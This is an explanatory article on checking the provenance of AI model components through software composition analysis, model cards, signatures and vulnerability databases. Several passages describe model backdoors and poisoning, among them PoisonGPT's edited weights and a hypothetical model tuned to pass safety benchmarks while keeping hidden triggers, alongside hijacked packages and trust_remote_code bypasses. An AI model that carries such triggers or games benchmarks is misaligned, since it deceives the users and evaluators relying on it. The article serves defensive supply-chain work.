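# Software composition analysis and model cards as checks on the provenance of AI model components

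## Components of an AI system and the questions provenance must answer

Software composition analysis and model cards are two ways to check where the parts of an AI system came from. Provenance is the documented, checkable history of who made a component, what they made it from, and how it reached the user. Software composition analysis (SCA) automatically lists the third-party components in a system and matches them to known vulnerabilities, malicious packages and licences. A model card is a document in which a model's publisher describes how the model was made, its intended use, its test results and its limits. SCA comes from software engineering, and model cards come from machine learning research. An organisation that builds on other people's models usually needs both, along with several further checks.

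Organisations need to know the provenance of AI models because most download a large model or rent access to one instead of training their own, and so depend on a supply chain. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC, 2026) defines a supply chain as all the businesses, people, processes, data and infrastructure that bring a product from its origin to its end user.

### A chat service taken apart

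Suppose a retailer runs a chat service that answers customers' questions about their orders. A Python program passes each question to a language model and returns the reply. The model started as a base model with eight billion weights that a laboratory trained and let anyone download, which makes it an open-weight model. A smaller firm fine-tuned that model on customer-support conversations. Somebody known only by a username then quantised the firm's version and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts models for download), and the retailer runs that copy.

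Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights by training the model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and roughly 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantised model fits on a cheaper graphics processor (GPU), usually with some loss of accuracy. Both operations rewrite the weight files, so a byte-for-byte comparison can no longer match the copy to the original.

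The retailer's server starts from a container image, a packaged file system that holds an operating system, Python and whatever else the program needs. Its builders probably started from an image published by another organisation. The server also needs GPU libraries, which are compiled code from the chip's maker, and Python packages: PyTorch for the arithmetic, a web framework, and the dozens of smaller packages they depend on. A serving engine such as vLLM loads the weights into the GPU's memory and schedules users' requests. All of this is ordinary software, and SCA tools build much of their list from package managers' records of it.

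A model arrives as a folder of files, and weights make up most of its size. The weights are serialised, which means they are written from a program's memory into a file so that another program can rebuild them later. Pickle, Python's own serialisation format, can run code when a program loads the file, while Safetensors and GGUF store weights as data rather than executable instructions. The folder also contains a configuration file, which gives the dimensions of the network; a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments that the model takes as input; and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into input text. A different tokenizer or template changes what reaches the weights, and therefore the answers, even if every weight is intact.

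The retailer may also use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without replacing it. The common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks for language-model applications, describes how serving platforms such as vLLM let an operator download an adapter and apply it to a model already in service. Adapters complicate any review because customers may then get answers from a combination of model and adapter that nobody has examined.

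The retailer stores almost nothing of two components, the data and any hosted model. The data consists of the laboratory's training text, the firm's support conversations, and any sample that the person behind the username used to calibrate the quantisation. These datasets shaped the weights, but the retailer has no copy of them. If the service sends its hardest questions to a commercial provider's hosted model, the retailer has a model name, a version label and a contract, but no model file.

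*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts the parts of an AI system into data, model, application and infrastructure. It also covers parts that a fuller service would have, such as filters that screen questions and replies, often with their own models, and an embedding model and vector database that find company documents to add to a question. Each has its own dependencies and update schedule. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, can miss much of this. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft warns that an SBOM for an AI system may leave out training data, pre-trained models, weights and configurations.

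### Origin, integrity, lineage and behaviour

When the retailer asks whether it can trust the username's copy, it is asking four questions: who made the component (origin), whether these are the bytes the maker published (integrity), what chain of base models and datasets the maker built it from (lineage), and what it does when it runs (behaviour). Behaviour is not strictly part of a component's history, but people investigate the history largely to predict behaviour, and the prediction can fail. Recent incidents show that a component can have a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another.

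In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and redacts personal information in text. Within weeks a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reported that its creators had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a Python file, loader.py, that fetched and ran an infostealer, malware that collects data such as saved passwords, on Windows machines. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the fake reached first place among trending repositories within 18 hours, with more than 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, mostly from automated accounts. A user who checked the integrity of the downloaded files by comparing them with those in the repository would have found a perfect match. Neither that check, the model card, nor the repository's popularity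 would have shown that the files did not come from OpenAI.

A component can have the correct name and come from the real project's account without being the maintainers' work. In March 2026 an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a Python package through which programs call many different model providers, and pushed two backdoored versions to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. "The published bytes" can therefore mean either what the maintainers released or what the index holds. The security vendor Indusface advises users to validate downloaded files with hashes or digital signatures, but a check against PyPI's own record would have passed, because the attacker's files were the ones on record. To reject them, users would have needed to compare them with an older or independent record, such as a list of versions approved before the attack.

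A model's lineage can remain unknown even when its origin and integrity are clear. According to Ngo, an outside organisation may be able to record only the vendor's name, model version and file hash for a closed-source model. These are enough to identify the product, but not to establish which data went into it or whether it descends from another company's model, with that company's licence terms attached.

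PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, shows that knowing a model's lineage does not establish how it behaves. Researchers directly changed some parameters of a real open model and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, where, as OWASP notes, it got past the site's safety features. The altered model still passed benchmarks and gave false facts only on specific prompts. Tracing it back to its reputable source model would not have revealed the edit. CoSAI notes more generally that changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect or may alter a model's behaviour dramatically.

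### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes in four kinds, and they differ in what it costs to fake them.

A publisher's statement is anything the maker or uploader writes about a component, including the model card, a licence tag, the line in a repository that names the base model, or a supplier's reply to a questionnaire. Statements can address all four questions and are often the only evidence available for lineage. They are also the easiest evidence to forge, as the copied Privacy Filter card shows.

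Static inspection means examining files without running the model. A reviewer can read a Python script, scan a pickle file for instructions that would execute on loading, or compare the shapes of the weights with the configuration file. The reviewer does not need to trust the uploader, but can find only what is visible in the file, and the meaning of eight billion numbers mostly is not. CoSAI attributes this difficulty to neural networks spreading what they learn over all their weighted connections, whereas traditional software keeps sensitive information at specific memory locations.

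Cryptographic proof uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature binds a hash to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NVIDIA now signs every model in its own catalogue. A user downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs a verification command, which prints "Verification succeeded" if the files are authentic and unaltered.

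Success there answers the questions of origin and integrity about as firmly as anything can. What more it answers depends on what the signer chose to sign. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three claims that a producer can make under a signature:

- an integrity claim, that model X has this hash;
- a provenance claim, that someone made model X by a stated process from stated inputs;
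- a property claim, that model X has some property, for instance a given score on a benchmark.

Each claim is qualified by "as attested by identity A". The cryptography guarantees that A made the claim and that it concerns exactly these files, but not that the claim is true. If A lied about the training data, the signature still verifies, and the user's remedy is to stop trusting A once the lie is discovered. CoSAI states that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also warns that an insider could alter a model after training but before it is signed at publication, in which case the publisher unknowingly signs the altered version.

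Even if the laboratory signed its base model, the retailer cannot use that signature to verify the anonymous uploader's copy, because fine-tuning and quantisation changed the hashes. CoSAI asks everyone who derives a model from another to sign the new one. This would extend the record to each derived model, but an uploader who signs nothing leaves a gap in it.

Observed behaviour is what a tester sees when the model loads or responds to inputs. A tester can load the model in an isolated environment and watch for unexpected network connections, or ask it questions and grade the answers. This is the only direct evidence of what a component does, but it covers only the situations the tester tried. Testing can therefore miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who fine-tunes a popular model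 to do well on safety benchmarks while keeping a few very specific triggers, and who relies on the good scores to attract users.

### What OWASP claims

OWASP considers two of these kinds of evidence weak: publishers' statements and static inspection. It acknowledges that users rely on model cards for information, but says the cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". An attacker can break into a supplier's account, or open one with a similar name, and use the documentation to win users' trust. OWASP also calls models "binary black boxes" and argues that inspecting them, unlike inspecting open-source code, offers little assurance of security. It therefore advises users to take models only from verifiable sources, check hashes and signatures to compensate for the lack of strong provenance, and keep a signed inventory of components. It also advises testing a model extensively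 in its intended use, because a model can be trained to pass published benchmarks.

The claim about cards seems almost undeniable for a card standing alone, since anyone can copy its text. But CoSAI proposes putting the card's contents under the publisher's signature, so that a copy in a stranger's repository would fail verification. A card can also be useful evidence about lineage, or about what the publisher tested, even if it doesn't prove who uploaded it.

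OWASP's claim about static inspection combines two tasks. Looking for a hidden tendency in the weights is as hopeless as OWASP suggests, or close to it. Looking for executable code in the files around the weights is much easier. For example, the malicious part of the fake Privacy Filter was a Python script, which a reviewer could have read before running anything. A fair test of OWASP's claim would therefore score the two tasks separately.

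OWASP also wrote that published models carried no strong assurances of provenance. NVIDIA's signed catalogue is now an exception, but a narrow one, because it covers only NVIDIA's own models.

In August 2026, OWASP issued a new edition of its LLM Top 10. Supply chain fell from third place to fourth, and its entry now includes what the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls "artifact-trust failure". The lower rank is weak evidence that the problem has eased, because supply chain fell when another risk, excessive agency, rose from sixth place to third. In addition, a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, and 6,639 classified incidents determine the rest.

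The 2025 entry relies on scenarios, several drawn from real attacks or demonstrations, and gives no rates. Researchers can still measure both of its claims. They can count how many model cards name a base model and check that name against the weights. They can also run scanners on files with known contents and record how many malicious files go undetected.

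## Listing the software and models a system uses

The retailer has to know that a component exists before checking it. SCA tools list ordinary packages automatically, though they make more mistakes than most users would expect. Models require a different kind of search because most projects name them only in program code.

### How an SCA tool builds its list

Syft, an open-source tool from Anchore, is a fairly typical example. According to Anchore's *How Syft Scans Software to Generate SBOMs*, it first identifies the type of input (such as a container image, directory or archive) and then runs a set of modules called catalogers, each of which searches for particular package types.

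For Python, the simplest evidence is a manifest, a file in which developers name the packages they want. The usual manifest, `requirements.txt`, lists direct dependencies, the packages that the developers' own code uses, but normally omits indirect dependencies, the packages that those packages need. Finding the indirect ones requires running a resolver, such as the one in pip, Python's installer. Given the line `transformers>=4.50`, pip looks for the newest release that fits, reads its requirements, repeats the process for each of them, and backtracks if two packages require incompatible versions of a third. The result depends on the date, because any new release can change it, and on the operating system and Python version.

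A lockfile, such as `poetry.lock` or `uv.lock`, stores the exact version the resolver selected for every package, direct or indirect. Anchore's *Capabilities* states that Syft gets indirect dependencies from either lockfile, but only direct ones from `requirements.txt`. The installed environment is even better evidence, because it shows what is on the machine regardless of what the manifest specifies. When pip installs a package, it also writes a metadata folder, with a name ending in `dist-info`, that gives the package's name and version.

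A container image is a stack of layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. By default, Syft scans the merged file system that a running container would see. It reads the `dist-info` folders and the operating system's own records, such as Debian's list of installed packages. Some programs are added to an image without a package manager, for instance when a build script downloads and unpacks a compiled file. Syft looks for these using binary fingerprints, which match known file names, such as `nginx` or `libpython*.so`, and then search the file for a version string. This works only for programs that somebody has written a pattern for.

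Each entry also needs an identifier that other tools can use. The usual one is the package URL, or purl, which joins a package's type, name and version. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`, which means version 2.5.3 of the package facenet-pytorch on PyPI. A tool that doesn't know the exact version leaves it out of the purl. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports six forms of entry for the package setuptools in the SBOMs collected for the study, and only the form with an exact version had a version in its purl. Without a version, a vulnerability lookup returns the flaws of every release.

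### Source, build and deployed image

A scan of the source repository is the easiest to arrange because it doesn't need a working build. It covers manifests, lockfiles and the code itself. It can't cover the base image the service will run on, and where developers didn't specify a version, the tool has to leave it blank or estimate it.

A scan during the build can use the resolver's result directly, so the versions it lists are exact. But it records only declared dependencies and the dependencies they bring in, not which code runs. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a BitTorrent library written in Java. One of its components, bt-dht, calls a function in Google's Guava library without declaring Guava as a dependency. The call works because another component, bt-core, brings Guava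 in. Guava therefore appears on the list, but nothing links it to bt-dht, so a reviewer checking which components use Guava would miss bt-dht.

A scan of the finished image comes closest to listing what the retailer runs, because it includes the operating system, the contents of the base image and anything a build script installed separately. It misses compilers and other build tools that affected the image but left no files in it. It also misses anything the service downloads after it starts, which in an AI system often includes the model.

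All of these scans can miss copied code. If somebody copies a vulnerable library into another package under a new name, the vulnerable code is still present but its original identity is lost. Rasheed and colleagues cite earlier work that found 419 such variants of one vulnerable release of org.json, a Java library. They expect AI code generators to make such copying more common, because the generators often write code directly into a program where a developer would have imported a package.

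The retailer would do best to scan the image for packages and the source code for models. It should also keep the lockfile, which shows why each package is there.

### How accurate the package lists are

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular GitHub repositories in October 2024 and repeated this a year later with newer versions of the tools. This produced 55,444 SBOMs. They measured agreement between each pair of tools by dividing the number of packages that appeared in both lists by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 40 packages, another lists 100, and 20 match, agreement is 20%.

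Average agreement in the first round was 7.84% for C and C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. Agreement was no better in the second round, at 8.42% for Python. Upgrading a tool also changed its results a great deal. For Python, a tool's 2024 and 2025 lists agreed by 46.96% on average.

The averages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. They include ScanCode, which found almost no Python dependencies, and they count it as disagreement when one tool includes indirect dependencies and another leaves them out. On Python, the two tools that agreed most were GitHub's gh-sbom and cdxgen, which comes from the group behind the SBOM format CycloneDX. They agreed on 32.83% of packages, or 50.45% when only the names had to match. Even with this pair, a customer who receives a list made with one tool can't expect to reproduce it with the other.

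Two tools can also agree on a wrong answer, so both research groups built reference lists of the repositories' actual dependencies. Wang and colleagues worked through the metadata and import statements of 100 Python repositories and checked the results by hand. Bhuiyan and colleagues, whose main study covers GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 repositories, used 200 repositories in each of three languages. For Python, they installed each repository's requirements in a fresh environment and recorded every package pip installed.

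The table gives results for Python as percentages. Precision is the share of a tool's entries that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key that the tool found. The last two columns cover only packages the tool identified correctly.

| Tool | Study | Precision | Recall | Correct version | Correct licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (gh-sbom) | Wang and colleagues | 73.8 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 8.7 |
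| cdxgen | Wang and colleagues | 29.8 | 43.0 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | Wang and colleagues | 14.5 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| Syft | Wang and colleagues | 17.7 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| GitHub | Bhuiyan and colleagues | 33.7 | 57.3 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | Bhuiyan and colleagues | 44.4 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| Syft | Bhuiyan and colleagues | 13.2 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivy | Bhuiyan and colleagues | 20.3 | 32.3 | 27.4 | 1.7 |

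The first row rests on only 36 repositories, because gh-sbom produces an empty file where the owner has switched off GitHub's dependency graph.

Microsoft's tool gets 11% of versions right in Wang and colleagues' study and 70% in Bhuiyan and colleagues', probably in large part because the studies define a right answer differently. The tool fills in nearly every version. In Wang and colleagues' sample, developers had given no version for 74.4% of the packages, and any version a tool supplied for those packages counted as wrong. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted the version that pip had just installed as right, so filling in versions helped the tool's score. For the retailer, the right version is the one on its server, so neither rule fits.

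Both studies scanned source repositories, so the low scores of Syft and Trivy may not apply to built images. On a built image, Syft would read the `dist-info` folders instead of loosely written requirements files. It should do much better there, but neither study measured this.

Missing versions cause several of the other errors. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs, and in 62% of cases the requirements file didn't specify one either. When a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's tool also omits everything that dependency needs. The tool gave a licence for 86.2% of PyPI packages with an exact version and for none of the others.

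The results look far better with lockfiles. On JavaScript projects that had one, GitHub's tool identified packages with 88.2% precision and 86.7% recall, and got 94.7% of licences right. The package figures are somewhat inflated because the answer key came from the same lockfiles that the tools could read. Still, an organisation that wants a reliable list should give its tools lockfiles to read.

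### What AI systems add

A Python package can declare the GPU libraries it needs as separate packages, which then appear on the list with their own versions. If its developers instead copy the compiled files into the package's own folder, the list may show only the Python package and not the libraries inside it. Syft has fingerprints for dozens of programs and libraries, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg, but Anchore lists none for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for computing on GPUs. Syft does record which shared libraries a compiled file imports, so a reviewer can see that a program needs CUDA but may not learn which release is present. The GPU driver is usually installed on the host machine, where an image scan can't find it.

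Installs from Git cause a different error. Developers sometimes install a package straight from its repository to get a fix that hasn't been released yet. The installed metadata may then give the same version number as an official release although the code differs, and the purl will point to the wrong code on PyPI. The inventory should therefore include the exact commit (a saved state of the repository), which pip stores with the repository's address in a separate file, `direct_url.json`.

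Models are the largest gap, because package managers generally don't install them. A program can obtain a model in several ways:

- A line of code names it. `AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")` uses Hugging Face's transformers library to download the model on first use and keep a copy in a cache. A package scan lists transformers and not the model.
- A configuration file, environment variable or command-line option names it, and the program loads whatever it finds there. Somebody can then replace the model without touching the code.
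- A request to a provider's API names a hosted model, such as gpt-4o.
- Nothing in the project names it. If a developer calls the transformers function `pipeline` with only a task, such as sentiment analysis, the library picks a default model.

### How often projects declare their models

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often open-source projects document which models they use. The study covered 401 GitHub applications, as they stood in February 2024, that had at least 100 stars and loaded models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. It excluded tutorials and toolkits. The researchers traced the loading calls through the code, partly by hand, and identified 381 different models.

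They report that 52.6% of the projects used more than one model (their count of 208 projects gives 51.9%). In 58.9% of the projects, the models' names appeared only in source code. Another 20.0% named some but not all of their models outside the code. Only 21.2%, or 85 projects, named all of them outside the code, and 62 of those did so only in documentation such as a README file, which is written for people and awkward for a tool to parse. At most 23 of the 401 projects had a complete list in configuration files. Only 13.5% of projects with several models named every model outside the code, compared with 29.5% of projects with a single model.

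Even fewer projects, 47 (12%), specified a model version, and all of them did so in the code that loads the model. For the others, finding every model name would still not establish which version of the weights the program loads.

A search can also list models that a system doesn't use. In 149 projects, some models could replace one another without changes to the surrounding program. One project, UMR, accepts any of four image networks for the same job, and a setting determines which one it uses. If a source scan reports all four, a reviewer still has to check the setting to see which one is in use.

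The sample is nearly three years old and contains only popular open-source projects. Companies may keep better internal records, but the retailer builds on open-source projects like these, so it depends on the records those projects keep.

Lists of models also need updating, though less often than lists of packages. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 projects through 4,988 releases. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third as often as software libraries did. Developers mostly added models and seldom removed them, so an old project's code may still refer to models that nobody uses.

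### What current tools detect

Some tools recognise model files on disk. According to Anchore, Syft catalogs `.gguf` and `.safetensors` files and can also scan a model in a container registry. It doesn't assign model files a purl type or match them to vulnerabilities. Its list of model formats leaves out pickle, which many older models still use. JFrog, which sells a package storage system called Artifactory, claims to cover 24 file extensions, including those for pickle, GGUF and Safetensors. Its scanner examines model files stored in Artifactory, and the company describes source-code scanning as "not applicable" to models. The scanner would therefore miss a model that the retailer's service downloads directly from Hugging Face.

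Other tools search source code. Endor Labs' *How to Discover Open Source AI Models in Your Code* lists the calls that the company's tool looks for, such as `pipeline`, `from_pretrained` and `snapshot_download`, and their equivalents in the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks. Endor Labs acknowledges that the list doesn't cover every way of loading a model. *Shadow Hugging Face Models in Code*, from the vendor Mend, describes using pattern matching to find model names written directly in a call, and AI to find names passed through a variable or function. Mend's tool doesn't support names assembled from several strings, or more complex assignments.

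For hosted models, *Generating an AIBOM* claims that Mondoo's scanner works on 20 programming languages and finds both the providers a program calls and the models it requests. AIROM, an open-source tool, looks for the names of hosted models in code and for weight files in several formats. SafeDep matches code in five languages against signatures of known providers and their software development kits. Such a match can show that a program calls OpenAI but not which model it requests.

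An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM extended to models and datasets. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has a generator that compiles an AIBOM when the user enters the name of a Hugging Face model, so it is useful only once somebody has found the model.

These descriptions come from the products' makers. A buyer can check them with little effort using a small repository that names one model in a call, one in a variable, one in a configuration file and one in an environment variable.

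### A worked inventory

Take a cut-down version of the retailer's service. Its `requirements.txt` has three lines:

```
fastapi==0.115.0
transformers>=4.50
torch
```

The Python program loads a small model that sorts questions by topic:

```
AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("example-lab/topic-small")
```

A separate vLLM server runs the chat model. It takes the name from its configuration file, `serve.yaml`:

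```
model: example-user/support-8b-4bit
```

The table shows what a scan of this source code can find. Results vary by tool, since some tools skip packages without a version or guess the version.

| Component | Package-only tool | Model discovery |
|---|---|---|
| fastapi | Yes, with exact version | Not needed |
| transformers | Yes, with a version range | Not needed |
| torch | Yes, without a version | Not needed |
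| Packages that these three need | No, unless the tool runs a resolver | Not needed |
| example-lab/topic-small | No | Yes, from the `from_pretrained` call |
| example-user/support-8b-4bit | No | Only if the search covers configuration files |

A scan of the built images would fill in the exact package versions and the indirect packages, but not the models, because both downloads happen when the service starts. If the developers had copied the weights into an image as Safetensors files, Syft would report those files.

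The chat model that answers customers is therefore the hardest entry to find. A search for Python loading calls misses it because the retailer's code contains none for this model. Searching the configuration files for the word "model" would probably reveal it, and so would asking the person who runs the server.

To find models that both searches miss, the retailer can start the service in a test environment with an empty model cache and check what it downloads. Hugging Face's software stores each download in a folder named after the model's repository, with a subfolder named after the commit. These names show the exact version even when the code doesn't specify one, and they reveal default models that no project file mentions. The retailer can then block the network and restart the service with the same cache. Any further download will fail, usually with an error message that names the model.

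A test run shows only what the service loads during that run. It will miss a model that loads only for a rare kind of question unless somebody asks one. Hosted models leave nothing in the cache, so the retailer has to find them in its code and settings, its record of outgoing connections, or the provider's bill.

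## Matching the list to vulnerabilities, malicious packages and licences

Once the retailer has its list, an SCA tool looks up each component in databases of known problems. The tool compares names and version numbers and usually ignores the component's code. This works well when somebody has publicly reported a flaw in a numbered release. It fails when an attacker has only just hijacked a package, and it hardly applies to model weights.

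### Databases and identifiers

Most published flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which lets different databases refer to the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and names the affected software by vendor and product, in a format called CPE. Python packages go by their name on PyPI instead, so a tool that relies on CPE must map each vendor and product to a package. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) describes this mapping as often ambiguous or incomplete.

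The GitHub Advisory Database and Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database avoid the problem by recording the package index, the package's name in that index and the affected versions. OSV also collects records from other databases, including GitHub's, so one flaw can appear under several identifiers. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) describes a flaw also listed as CVE-2026-44827 and GHSA-j7w6-vpvq-j3gm. A tool that ignores these aliases may report the flaw three times.

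### An advisory for diffusers, step by step

That flaw is in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library has roughly seven million downloads a month, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). Some model repositories contain their own Python code, and a setting called `trust_remote_code` should block this code until the user allows it. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe two ways around the block that they found and three that a GitHub user called Vancir reported. All five worked because the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at a later one, so code could reach the later stage unchecked. The five bypasses fall under three CVE numbers.

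| CVE | Situation in which a repository's code could run | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | The user takes pipeline code from a second repository, or loads a local copy that contains code | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The user loads a malicious repository in the ordinary way | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changes while the user is downloading it | 7.5 |

Suppose the retailer also runs a service that generates product images, and its lockfile lists diffusers 0.37.1. The advisory for the first CVE is OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026).

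The tool first normalises the package name. PyPI ignores capitalisation and treats hyphens, underscores and dots alike, so `Diffusers` and `diffusers` refer to the same package. Its purl is `pkg:pypi/diffusers@0.37.1`, which matches the package in the advisory.

The tool then checks the version. The advisory covers every release before 0.38.0, so 0.37.1 is affected. The tool has to compare the parts of a version as numbers. In text order "0.4.0" comes after "0.38.0", so a tool that compared text would miss ten or so old releases that have the flaw. Python's rules place `0.38.0.dev0` before 0.38.0, so a tool may flag a development build installed from Git even if its code already includes the fix.

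If the list has a range instead of a version, the tool can only compare the versions the project allows with the versions that have the flaw. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) defines guaranteed exposure as every allowed version being vulnerable, and potential exposure as only some being vulnerable. A requirement of `diffusers<0.38` is guaranteed exposure, while `diffusers>=0.30` is potential exposure because it also allows the fixed release. Of 378,573 PyPI packages, 4,655 required a vulnerable version of some dependency and another 141,044 (37%) allowed one. The study used only 67 CVEs, so a full count would presumably be higher. Potential exposure is a weak warning, though, because a fresh installation normally gets the newest allowed release.

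### Severity, exploitation and reachability

A real project may get hundreds of matches, so the retailer has to decide which to deal with first.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-44513 scores 8.8, or "high", because an attacker can work over a network without an account on the victim's machine, the attack is simple, and success gives deep access to data and systems. It isn't rated "critical" because the victim has to load a model. CVE-2026-45804 has the same ratings except that the attack is harder, which lowers the score to 7.5. The attacker would have to change the repository within a window that Zaban and Shani measured at about 0.3 seconds.

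CVSS describes what an attack could do but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Tools consult the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA for evidence of actual attacks. Many also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days. CraftedSignal's *Diffusers TOCTOU Vulnerability Leads to Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists CVE-2026-44513 with an EPSS score of 0.85% and no KEV entry. MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), the CVE record for CVE-2026-44827, includes CISA's assessment that a proof of concept exists, that attackers can't readily automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives them total control. On these figures, the retailer needn't stop other work to upgrade, but it should upgrade this year.

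The last step, reachability analysis, checks whether the retailer's program can run the vulnerable code. A tool traces which functions the program calls, directly or through other packages, and looks for a path to the flaw. This can remove many findings. Mandl and colleagues cite earlier work on Java packages in which tracing individual functions gave much lower estimates of exposure than counting dependencies. Python is harder to trace because a program can look up a function by name while it runs.

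The picture service calls `DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained` on a local folder, so it reaches the function in the advisory, but whether it is at risk depends on what the folder contains. If the folder holds no Python files, an exploit of CVE-2026-44513 has no code to run, and the advisory recommends checking for such files as a stopgap. But the folder's contents can change, and CVE-2026-44827 applies if a developer later points the same call at a Hugging Face repository. A call trace alone would miss both conditions. Upgrading to 0.38.0 fixes all five variants and takes less time than this analysis. Reachability analysis is more useful when an upgrade would break something, or when the retailer has to choose among a hundred upgrades.

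### How often scanners miss flaws or report extra ones

Mandl and colleagues tested the matching on its own by giving five tools and services exact package versions. They took 1,000 cases from OSV, 250 from each of four package ecosystems, where a case is one flaw in one version of one package. The PyPI results, from 28 March 2026, were:

| Tool or service | Cases found, of 250 | Cases missed | Extra reports, not in OSV | Share of reports in OSV |
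|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 237 | 13 | 119 | 67% |
| Trivy | 234 | 16 | 90 | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 | 35 | 320 | 40% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 195 | 55 | 172 | 53% |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 172 | 78 | 89 | 66% |

Snyk missed 5% of the Python cases and Dependency-Track missed 31%. Yet Dependency-Track found all 500 cases from Maven and npm, the main ecosystems for Java and JavaScript. Its overall recall of 91% is therefore a poor guide to how it handles an AI project, which is mostly Python.

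Some of the extra reports may be real flaws that OSV lacked that day rather than false alarms, but the study had no separate way to check. It also couldn't measure flaws missing from both OSV and all the tools. The source databases do have gaps. Of the 67 CVEs for Python packages that Mahon and colleagues picked, 26 were absent at the time from the Python Packaging Advisory Database, one of the sources OSV draws on.

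Part of the difference between tools arises because only 203 of the 250 PyPI cases had a CVE number, which puts tools that rely on CVEs at a disadvantage. The tools also had perfect input, whereas in practice a scanner misses every flaw in a package that its component list leaves out.

Some of the diffusers records could mislead a scanner. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) has a range that ends at 0.38.0, but its list of individual versions stops at 0.16.0, so a tool that read only the list would report the retailer's 0.37.1 as unaffected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) marks its advisory as withdrawn, although the CVE record and the Python advisory are both still active. Debian's *CVE-2026-45804* carries the label "NOT-FOR-US" because Debian doesn't distribute diffusers, so a scanner that used only the operating system's data would find nothing. One correct record among the three CVEs is still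 enough for a tool to recommend the right upgrade.

Scanners also can't report a flaw until someone publishes a record of it. Zaban and Shani reported their two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026, the fix came out on 30 April, and OSV's first advisory is dated 7 May. For those seven weeks, a scan of diffusers 0.37.1 would have shown none of these flaws. They also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which the retailer's chat service uses. This flaw can let a repository's owner replace code after the user has approved it. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani give no CVE number for it.

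The retailer therefore has to repeat the lookup even when its own software hasn't changed. In July 2026 another diffusers flaw appeared that could let a crafted model index make the library read weight files outside the model's folder, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-65920* (2026).

### Hijacked packages: Trivy and LiteLLM

A vulnerability is usually a mistake that sits in the code for months before anyone finds it, whereas a hijacked release is dangerous as soon as it is published, before any database lists it.

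On 19 March 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an attacker with stolen credentials published a malicious version (0.69.4) of Trivy, one of the scanners in the table above. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub's automated builds, to malware that steals credentials. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* puts the exposure at about three hours for the malicious release and twelve for the redirected tags. Two malicious container images followed on 22 March and stayed up for about ten hours. The last exposure ended about 20 hours before the CVE record was published on the evening of 23 March.

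Version matching doesn't work for the redirected tags, because a project that specified an old version of trivy-action by its tag could get clean code one day and malware the next under the same version number. The advice in OSV's record is to specify the full commit hash, which an attacker can't redirect.

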